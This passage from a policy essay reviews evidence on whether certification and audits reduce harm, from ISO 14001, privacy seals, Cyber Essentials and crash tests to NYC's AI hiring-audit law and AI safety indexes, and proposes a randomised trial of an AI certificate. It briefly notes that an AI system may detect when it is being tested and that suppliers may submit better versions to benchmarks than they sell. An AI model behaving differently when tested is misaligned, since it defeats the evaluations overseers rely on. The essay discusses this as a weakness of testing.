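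Some of these studies prove very little. Szymanski and Tiwari (2004) reported that 75% of 264 certified American factories had reduced their toxic emissions, but did not look at uncertified ones, which might have done the same. Larger studies conflict with each other. In a sample of 3,709 American plants, of which only 151 had certificates, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified plants cut emissions more. King and colleagues used the same national register of toxic releases to study 7,899 facilities and found no significant relationship between certification and performance.

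Accounting better for differences between firms that certify and firms that don't has not settled whether certification reduces harm. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 66 Swedish manufacturers with an environmental management system and 50 without one over 12 years, and accounted for how much each adopter was already improving before it adopted the system. The certified firms did no better on air emissions, water emissions, waste, energy or other resources. With 116 firms, though, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

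*Greener standards* itself found more favourable results among 512 multinational companies between 2013 and 2022. Companies that adopted ISO 14001 more widely later used less energy for their output, emitted less greenhouse gas per unit of energy and relied more on renewables. Their emissions per unit of non-renewable energy did not fall. The analysis controls for each company's past performance, but companies chose whether to certify, and managers who decide to go green may buy renewable energy and seek certification at the same time. In *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016) warn that the standard statistical corrections for this problem may not be enough. They also found that the effect varies by country and type of pollution.

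The average may hide a larger benefit for the worst polluters. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu found that certification of American transport equipment makers reduced on-site toxic releases only among the 10% of factories that released the most, and did not reduce off-site releases. The dirtiest plants also improved most in the Gujarat experiment, so an AI certificate might do the most good at companies that would never volunteer for it.

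Published studies probably lean towards favourable results. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, screened 2,796 papers and kept the 94 that met their quality standards. They complained that researchers keep using similar methods, which "tend to produce quite predictable and optimistic results". One reason findings conflict may be that some certified companies reorganise their production, while others write the documents, pass the audit and carry on as before.

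Certified companies can also do better commercially without becoming much safer. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. But their injury rates fell only slightly, and the total cost of their injuries did not fall. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so these results don't mean it failed at its purpose.

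### Website seals and cyber security certificates

TRUSTe's privacy seal, which appeared on sites such as eBay and Microsoft's, seems to have attracted untrustworthy applicants. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites as a customer might. The software signed up at each site with a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware.

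| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Sites certified by TRUSTe were still more likely than uncertified ones to be untrustworthy when Edelman allowed for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He blames weak requirements and weak checks. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves, and it did not conclude that any of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change anything. The membership also seems to have got worse. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

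TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed, that every successful applicant had to change something first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The last objection has some force, because TRUSTe's rules allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week, so a site could be untrustworthy by Edelman's measure and still qualify for the seal. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But ordinary users presumably took the seal to mean that a site was safe, so Edelman's measure is more useful to them.

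Edelman's figures are compatible with the claim that every applicant had to make changes, because certification could have improved each site slightly while attracting sites that were much worse to begin with. The study is therefore good evidence that the seal misled users, but poor evidence of how certification affected the sites.

BBBOnLine, a rival that examined applicants more thoroughly, had a much lower rate of bad sites in the table, but the difference is not statistically significant. It had three bad sites, and about seven would have matched the general rate. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and closed its privacy scheme to new ones. Strict checks may produce a more reliable seal, but they are slow, and companies can go to an easier certifier.

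Figures on Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate, launched in 2014, may overstate how well it works. To qualify, an organisation must have five basic protections, including firewalls, controls on user accounts and prompt security updates. It assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers, while the more expensive Plus version adds independent tests. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, a UK minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim and that "we can now prove" the scheme works.

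The 92% figure proves much less than that. According to the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, it comes from the provider of the free insurance bundled with the certificate. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* says this policy is for organisations with a turnover under £20 million and pays at most £25,000. Some holders may forget they have it, which would also reduce claims. An earlier figure of 80% came from comparing organisations that had the same policy, but selection could explain even that result. In the example at the start of this section, certified companies would have exactly 80% fewer incidents if every careful company and no careless one had a certificate.

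The government's evaluation, DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), did not resolve this. Consultants surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. They considered surveying organisations before and after certification, but chose to compare the two groups because it was quicker. They did not match the groups, and they did not try to measure successful attacks, which are infrequent and which victims often don't disclose. Instead they asked for opinions, and found, for example, that 82% of users were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations without the certificate were about as confident in their own security, and users said they would very probably have adopted the controls anyway.

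The evidence for the controls themselves is better. DSIT cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. The controls stopped 99% of them, while none were stopped without the controls. In a later study of 20 smaller companies, the controls fully stopped 69% and partly stopped 29%. If the controls work, a certificate helps to the extent that it gets more organisations to use them properly. Whether it does is uncertain, partly because 36% of the certification bodies in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* lacked confidence that they and their competitors assess consistently.

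DSIT's survey included 53 organisations that held a certificate for ISO 27001, the management-system standard for information security, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of Cyber Essentials' five basic controls. An organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent standard for AI, could similarly lack a basic safeguard.

Government contracts might allow a fairer test of Cyber Essentials. About a third of users first got the certificate mainly because a contract required it, not because they were already careful. Researchers could compare the number of attacks on suppliers whose contracts began to require the certificate with the number on similar suppliers whose contracts did not.

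### Crash tests and road deaths

Crash tests have a much clearer relationship with harm. Since 2003 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, has driven a 1,500 kg barrier into the side of new cars at 50 km/h and rated the damage to the car and the dummies. Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, compared these ratings with what happened on American roads between 2000 and 2009:

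| Rating for protecting the driver | Driver deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes |
|---|---|
| Good | 92 |
| Acceptable | 136 |
| Marginal | 190 |
| Poor | 347 |

Cautious people might buy safer cars, so Teoh and Lund measured the risk of dying once a crash had happened, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Drivers of cars rated good were still 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. Every car in the study had side airbags for the head and torso, so all of them would have met a requirement to fit such airbags, although their death rates differed almost fourfold.

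It is harder to say how many lives the ratings saved. Only 17% of the cars tested in 2003 were rated good, but by 2010 all tested cars were. Manufacturers probably redesigned some cars to get a better rating, but they had also promised to fit more airbags, and new federal rules were coming. Teoh and Lund, who worked for IIHS, show that the test predicts deaths very well, but not how cars would have developed without it.

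A successful test eventually stops being informative because nearly every product does well on it. By 2012, almost every new car had a good rating in one of the IIHS frontal tests, so IIHS added a harder one in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of cars rated good in the new test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. That benefit is worthwhile, but much smaller than the one found for the side test.

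### What carries over to AI

The schemes differ in what the checker examines and who pays for the check:

| Scheme | What the checker examines | Who pays | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA inspections | The workplace | Government | Inspections by a market surveillance authority |
| Crash tests | The product | Insurers | A hidden benchmark |
| ISO 14001 | The management system | The certified company | ISO/IEC 42001 |
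| TRUSTe | Largely the applicant's own statements | The certified company | A trustmark on a company's website |
| Cyber Essentials | Five controls, with tests only for Plus | The certified company | A short list of compulsory safeguards |

The strongest results come from the two schemes in which the checkers look directly at the workplace or the product and the company does not pay them. Five schemes are too few to show which of these features matters, and crash tests have benefited from a fairly stable problem. But the Gujarat experiment also suggests that independent payment and repeat measurements help, so it would be reasonable to build both into an AI certificate from the start.

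Crash tests are the most attractive model, but also the hardest to copy. The United States keeps a record of every fatal road crash, which let Teoh and Lund compare crash-test ratings with deaths. No similar record exists of nurses whom software wrongly rejected. A car also changes little after it leaves the factory, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Finally, an AI system may be able to detect that it is being tested, which a car cannot easily do.

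ISO 14001 is a more realistic guide to what ISO/IEC 42001 will achieve by itself. Based on its record, a government should expect a modest average benefit at best, and possibly none.

### A trial of an AI certificate

Suppose an independent institute wants to know whether a new certificate makes CV-screening tools better at finding good nurses. It recruits 60 suppliers that want the certificate, including Larkfield. There are too few assessors to certify them all at once, so the institute draws lots to decide which 30 go first and which 30 wait 18 months. The study therefore withholds no certification that the assessors could have provided. Every supplier agrees in advance to unannounced tests.

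Sixty suppliers are far too few to detect a change in rare incidents, but a score based on 1,000 CVs contains much more information than a yes or no. Suppose the tools' miss rates would normally differ with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that allowing for each tool's score before the lottery reduces this to 1.2. The smallest difference that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is then about:

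2.8 × 1.2 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The institute would collect several outcomes a year after the lottery, since each has a different weakness:

| Outcome | How the institute measures it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Undercover miss rate | Fresh nursing CVs, sent through ordinary customer accounts | It covers only the kinds of job in the sample |
| Official miss rate | The hidden benchmark, with the supplier's knowledge | Suppliers may submit a better version than they sell |
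| Career-break result | Altered CVs mixed into real applications, with the employers' agreement | It covers one known fault |
| Incidents | Complaints and corrections recorded by suppliers, employers and equality bodies | Companies that look harder find more |

The undercover miss rate should be the main outcome, because it is closest to what employers actually get. Reported incidents would be a bad choice, because they also depend on how carefully suppliers look for faults. Suppose the waiting suppliers' tools have 100 faults, and the suppliers notice and report 20% of them. Certification reduces the faults to 70, but getting certified also leads suppliers to look for them, so they report 50%. Reported incidents rise from 20 to 35 even though there are 30% fewer faults. To avoid this problem, the institute could have recruiters read the same number of randomly chosen rejected applications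 for every tool.

The institute also needs each supplier's version history and audit findings, and employers have to keep the CVs long enough to check them. The recruiters who judge the CVs should not know which tools are certified. Repeating the undercover test after three, six and 12 months would show whether the benefit fades as suppliers update their tools.

Before the lottery, the institute should publish a plan that names the main outcome, the measurement date and the analysis method, and promise to publish whatever it finds. The national OSHA trial had a registered plan too. With four independent outcomes and no plan, a useless certificate has a 19% chance of appearing to affect at least one of them, and its supporters would naturally emphasise that one.

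The plan should also state how large an improvement would justify the certificate. One percentage point seems a fair minimum. If 2,000 of the hospital group's 10,000 applicants deserve an interview, a one-point improvement finds 20 more of them every year. The 95% interval in this trial would extend about 0.6 points either side of the result, which leads to a simple rule:

| Fall in the undercover miss rate | Example | Decision |
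|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 1 point | 1.8 points (1.2 to 2.4) | Keep the standard |
| The interval includes 1 point | 0.9 points (0.3 to 1.5) | Recruit more suppliers before deciding |
| The whole interval is below 1 point | 0.2 points (−0.4 to 0.8) | Revise the standard and repeat the trial; drop it if the second trial also fails |

How to revise the standard depends on why it failed. If the audit records and a few unannounced visits confirm that suppliers met every requirement, the requirements are wrong. If suppliers got the certificate without meeting them, the assessors are the problem. If the miss rate fell in official tests but not in undercover ones, suppliers have probably learned to pass the test, and the certifier should switch to undercover testing.

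The people who sell the certificate should not decide whether to drop it, since they would lose income if they did. A government could take that decision from them by requiring the certificate in public contracts for only three years and making renewal depend on the trial's results. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent checks on the quality of audits. The same money could pay for a trial, as long as no funder can stop publication.

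Even a successful trial would leave some doubt about how certification would affect companies that never wanted it. They might gain more from it, as the worst polluters did from ISO 14001, or they might do the minimum to pass. Introducing a compulsory certificate in stages, with the order of regions or industries drawn by lot, would test this.

No trial of this kind could show whether certification prevents catastrophes. If ten developers of the most advanced AI each had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the world would see about one a century, which is too few to show whether a slightly better standard had helped. Researchers could instead test the audits by hiding ten serious violations in a set of realistic company records and systems, assigning auditors at random to two methods, and counting how many violations each method finds. A method that misses seven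 of the ten is unlikely to prevent much harm.

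## What independent studies of AI companies and AI rules have found

Direct evidence on AI is more recent than the evidence on factories and cars. Researchers have mainly checked whether companies published what a law required or did what they had promised. Several studies are about New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools like Larkfield's.

This law lets an employer use an automated tool to choose among applicants only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

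### The impact ratio

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the impact ratio, the statistic at the centre of each audit. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates a group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The groups are defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these.

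Suppose the hospital group is in New York, and 8,000 women and 2,000 men apply for its nursing jobs. Larkfield's tool scores them all, and the recruiter reads the top 2,000 CVs:

| | Women | Men | Men's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 2,000 | 1,680 (21%) | 320 (16%) | 0.76 |
| Above the median score | 4,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The tool breaks this rule at the hospital group's cut-off. But because it is a scoring tool, the audit would report the second row, which looks perfectly fair. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so the group could keep using the tool even if the audit reported 0.76.

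The audit would be no better at finding the career-break fault. Suppose 500 of the women have taken a career break, and the tool puts none of them in the top 2,000 but selects everyone else at the same rate. The impact ratio for women would still be 0.94, even at the hospital group's own cut-off.

### Few published audits

"Null Compliance", an early study of the law by Wright and colleagues, searched employers' websites and found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, as Gerchick and colleagues report. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8.

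Wright and colleagues did not conclude that most employers were breaking the law. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Under the city's rules, a tool qualifies if its output is the only factor in a decision, is the most important one, or overrides conclusions based on other factors. The hospital group could say that its recruiter makes the decisions. This argument would be weak, since the ranking alone eliminates 8,000 people, but an outsider could not learn that from the group's website.

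An employer without a published audit may therefore have no such tool, may use one in a way that the law doesn't cover, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. To find out how common each explanation is, an inspector would have to examine how a random sample of these employers hire.

The high ratios are also less reassuring than they look, because an employer whose audit goes badly can stop using the tool or decide that the law never applied to it. In either case, the public may never see the result.

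Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, spent hundreds of hours on a larger search. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published an audit, although more than 98% use software to track applicants. That gap overstates non-compliance, because some tracking software does not rank applicants and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

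In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the 96% in the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one of them is.

Missing data make even the published ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 200 applicants known to belong to one group (20%), the group selected most often has a rate of 22%, and another 100 applicants did not give their race or sex. The reported impact ratio for the first group is 0.91. If all 100 belonged to that group, its selection rate would be 13% and its ratio 0.61 if the tool rejected them all, or 47% and 2.12 if it selected them all.

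Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that one group is unlikely to account for all the missing applicants. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is probably more realistic but still high.

Some audits revealed little about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so the hospital group could in theory publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data if they have too few real applications, and one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) traces such problems to the city's rules, which largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what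 evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The audits are also hard to follow from year to year. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The researchers recommend that the enforcing agency run a public archive. An archive would make the next study much easier, but it would not show whether the law has reduced discrimination. Researchers would need to compare whom employers hired before and after the law to determine that, and these studies looked only at the audits and notices.

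### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, called the city's information line with test complaints and re-examined 32 companies that the city had already reviewed.

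*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that the department had found one problem at those companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations. It also reports that only three of the 12 test calls reached the right place. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The 17 potential violations are better evidence of non-compliance than the small number of published audits. All 32 companies had published an audit, so they had apparently accepted that the law applied to them. The Comptroller's staff questioned the audits' quality, data and methods, the auditors' independence, and how the companies published the results. But the violations are unproven, several may concern the same company, and the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

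The department received only two complaints in two years. It told the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

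The department's defence is weak. A rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether a tool was biased, and most of those who tried to complain by phone may not have got through, so two complaints do not show how many employers break the law. An agency that does not look for violations will have little evidence of them. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a company that carries out these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the department's own list of what it would not do supports their criticism.

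### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much AI companies disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covers 13 companies. The index lists 100 kinds of information, such as the size of the training data or the rules on acceptable use, and gives a company one point for each kind it discloses in enough detail.

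Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 index, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could respond before the scores became final. Some corrected mistakes and others disclosed more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. That looks like a sharp reversal, but the list of companies changed too. Six companies took part in all three years:

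| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

For these six, the fall in 2025 was 11 points instead of 17. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers rewrote, split or merged earlier questions to make the other 36. Some became harder, so part of the 11-point fall is due to stricter marking. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

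The rise in 2024 is also hard to interpret. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published, while in 2024 companies could submit new information, which accounts for much of the improvement. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that didn't, partly because only they could supply unpublished details and partly, perhaps, because more open companies are more willing to take part.

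The best evidence of a real decline comes from individual answers. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much training data it had used and OpenAI named the company whose computers it used, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. A change in the questions cannot explain these cases, but there are too few to show how large the decline was. The researchers could have measured it by also scoring the 2025 reports against the 2024 questions, much as the hospitals would keep some old CVs in each round of their benchmark.

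Companies object less to the scoring than to disclosing so much. For 27 of the 100 items, Anthropic's reason was that the information was proprietary. Google argued that figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. Ten other companies did not take part. One said it was not really an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which want to know what they are buying, and it put the cost of its model at about $10 million. A company that has spent far more has more to lose by revealing how it made its model. The security argument is less convincing as a general defence of secrecy, since Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about how they prevent the theft of their models to earn the point for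 doing so.

The index gives points for disclosure, not for good results, so a high score does not mean that a company's models are safe. The index still identifies information that an assessor would need. Only four of the 13 companies evaluated the risks of their model before release and published the results at the time. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders could not judge how much the overlap had raised its test scores.

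### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and existential safety (preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity). Seven volunteer experts read a file of public documents and answers to a company survey, then give letter grades with short justifications. The grades correspond to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

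| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower grade and one got a higher one. Some of these changes may be very small. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02, and one slightly harsher reviewer could account for that. The drops from D to F at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss.

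The evidence also varies between editions. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. A company that starts answering the survey could get a better grade without becoming safer.

The AI Safety Index relies more on judgement than the transparency index does. For example, its reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Two experts could agree on the facts of a company's military work but grade the company differently because they disagree about whether AI companies should do such work. The facts can also be disputed. The American government has alleged that leading Chinese AI companies have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

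But judgement also lets the index cover questions that a yes-or-no list would miss, such as whether a published safety plan is any good. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety. The reviewers called the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate" and questioned the reliance on methods that detect dangerous behaviour without preventing it. That is the opinion of seven people, but a company that believes in its plan could respond by publishing the plan and the evidence.

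In both indexes, Anthropic did best among the developers of the most advanced models, and xAI and Mistral were near the bottom. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both indexes depend heavily on what companies publish. Ten of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index are about sharing information, and a secretive company may do badly on the others only because reviewers have nothing to read. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

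### Promises to governments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Some of the researchers also work on the transparency index, which uses a similar method.

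On average, companies had published evidence for 53% of the items. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had committed to report on their models' capabilities and safety, but they had not otherwise promised to publish what they did, and some had good reason to keep security measures secret. The transparency index later found that eight of its 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models, partly because the index had asked them. The two studies cover different companies, but their results suggest that some of the zeros went to companies that had acted on their promises without publishing what they did.

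The scores can also be too generous. Four of the 30 items concern labelling AI-generated images and sound, and companies that generate neither received those points automatically, adding 13 percentage points to their scores. Other commitments were too vague to test properly. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The two scorers at first agreed on only 76% of the items, compared with 89% for the transparency index. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

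The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would have done this anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, but the first seven were probably already doing more of what the White House asked.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them and require companies to report on their progress, for example after six months. A similar study of the 2026 White House accord would face some of the same difficulties, because the accord's promise of independent auditors is also vague.

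The evidence on the 2024 Seoul summit is less direct. Companies there promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for unacceptable risk. In the transparency index, seven of the 13 companies disclosed such thresholds in 2025. Mistral and xAI did not, although both had signed the Seoul commitments. The index did not measure whether companies act when a model reaches a threshold.

### Changes to companies' own safety frameworks

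According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable replacement.

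The companies have a reasonable argument for changing these pledges. If one developer pauses alone while less careful rivals continue, the world may be no safer. But this was just as true when they made the pledges, and customers and governments may have relied on those commitments since.

These revisions also affect how researchers should study compliance. Suppose a developer promises to stop training if a model can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. A model then comes close to that level, and the developer replaces "stop training" with "consider additional safeguards". An auditor checking the company against its current framework would find no violation. Researchers therefore need to keep every version of a framework and compare the date each change took effect with the company's test results. A revision made six months before a model approached the threshold would be much less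 suspicious than one made a week before.

Outsiders can compare the published versions of a framework, but they usually cannot see all the test results or find out who made which decisions. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should help, but auditors should also report how each framework changed during the year. Otherwise, a developer could weaken its framework every year and still pass each audit.

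### The missing evidence on AI certificates

None of these studies compares companies that hold an ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificate with companies that don't, so they provide no evidence on whether either certificate reduces harm. Few companies can yet have completed a three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certification cycle, and AIUC-1 is even newer.

Researchers could check which companies in the two indexes hold a certificate, but this would not be very informative. There are too few companies, the more careful ones may be more likely to apply, and the indexes mostly measure what companies disclose.

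The certifiers have more useful data. AIUC could publish how many agents fail its quarterly tests, what they fail on and how long the companies take to fix the faults. Bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 could publish the number of major nonconformities they find at the first audit and at each later one. A fall in these numbers would be encouraging but ambiguous, because auditors also find fewer problems when they become more lenient. It would be better for someone with no stake in the certificates to buy access to a random sample of certified and uncertified agents, attack them all in the same ways and publish the results.
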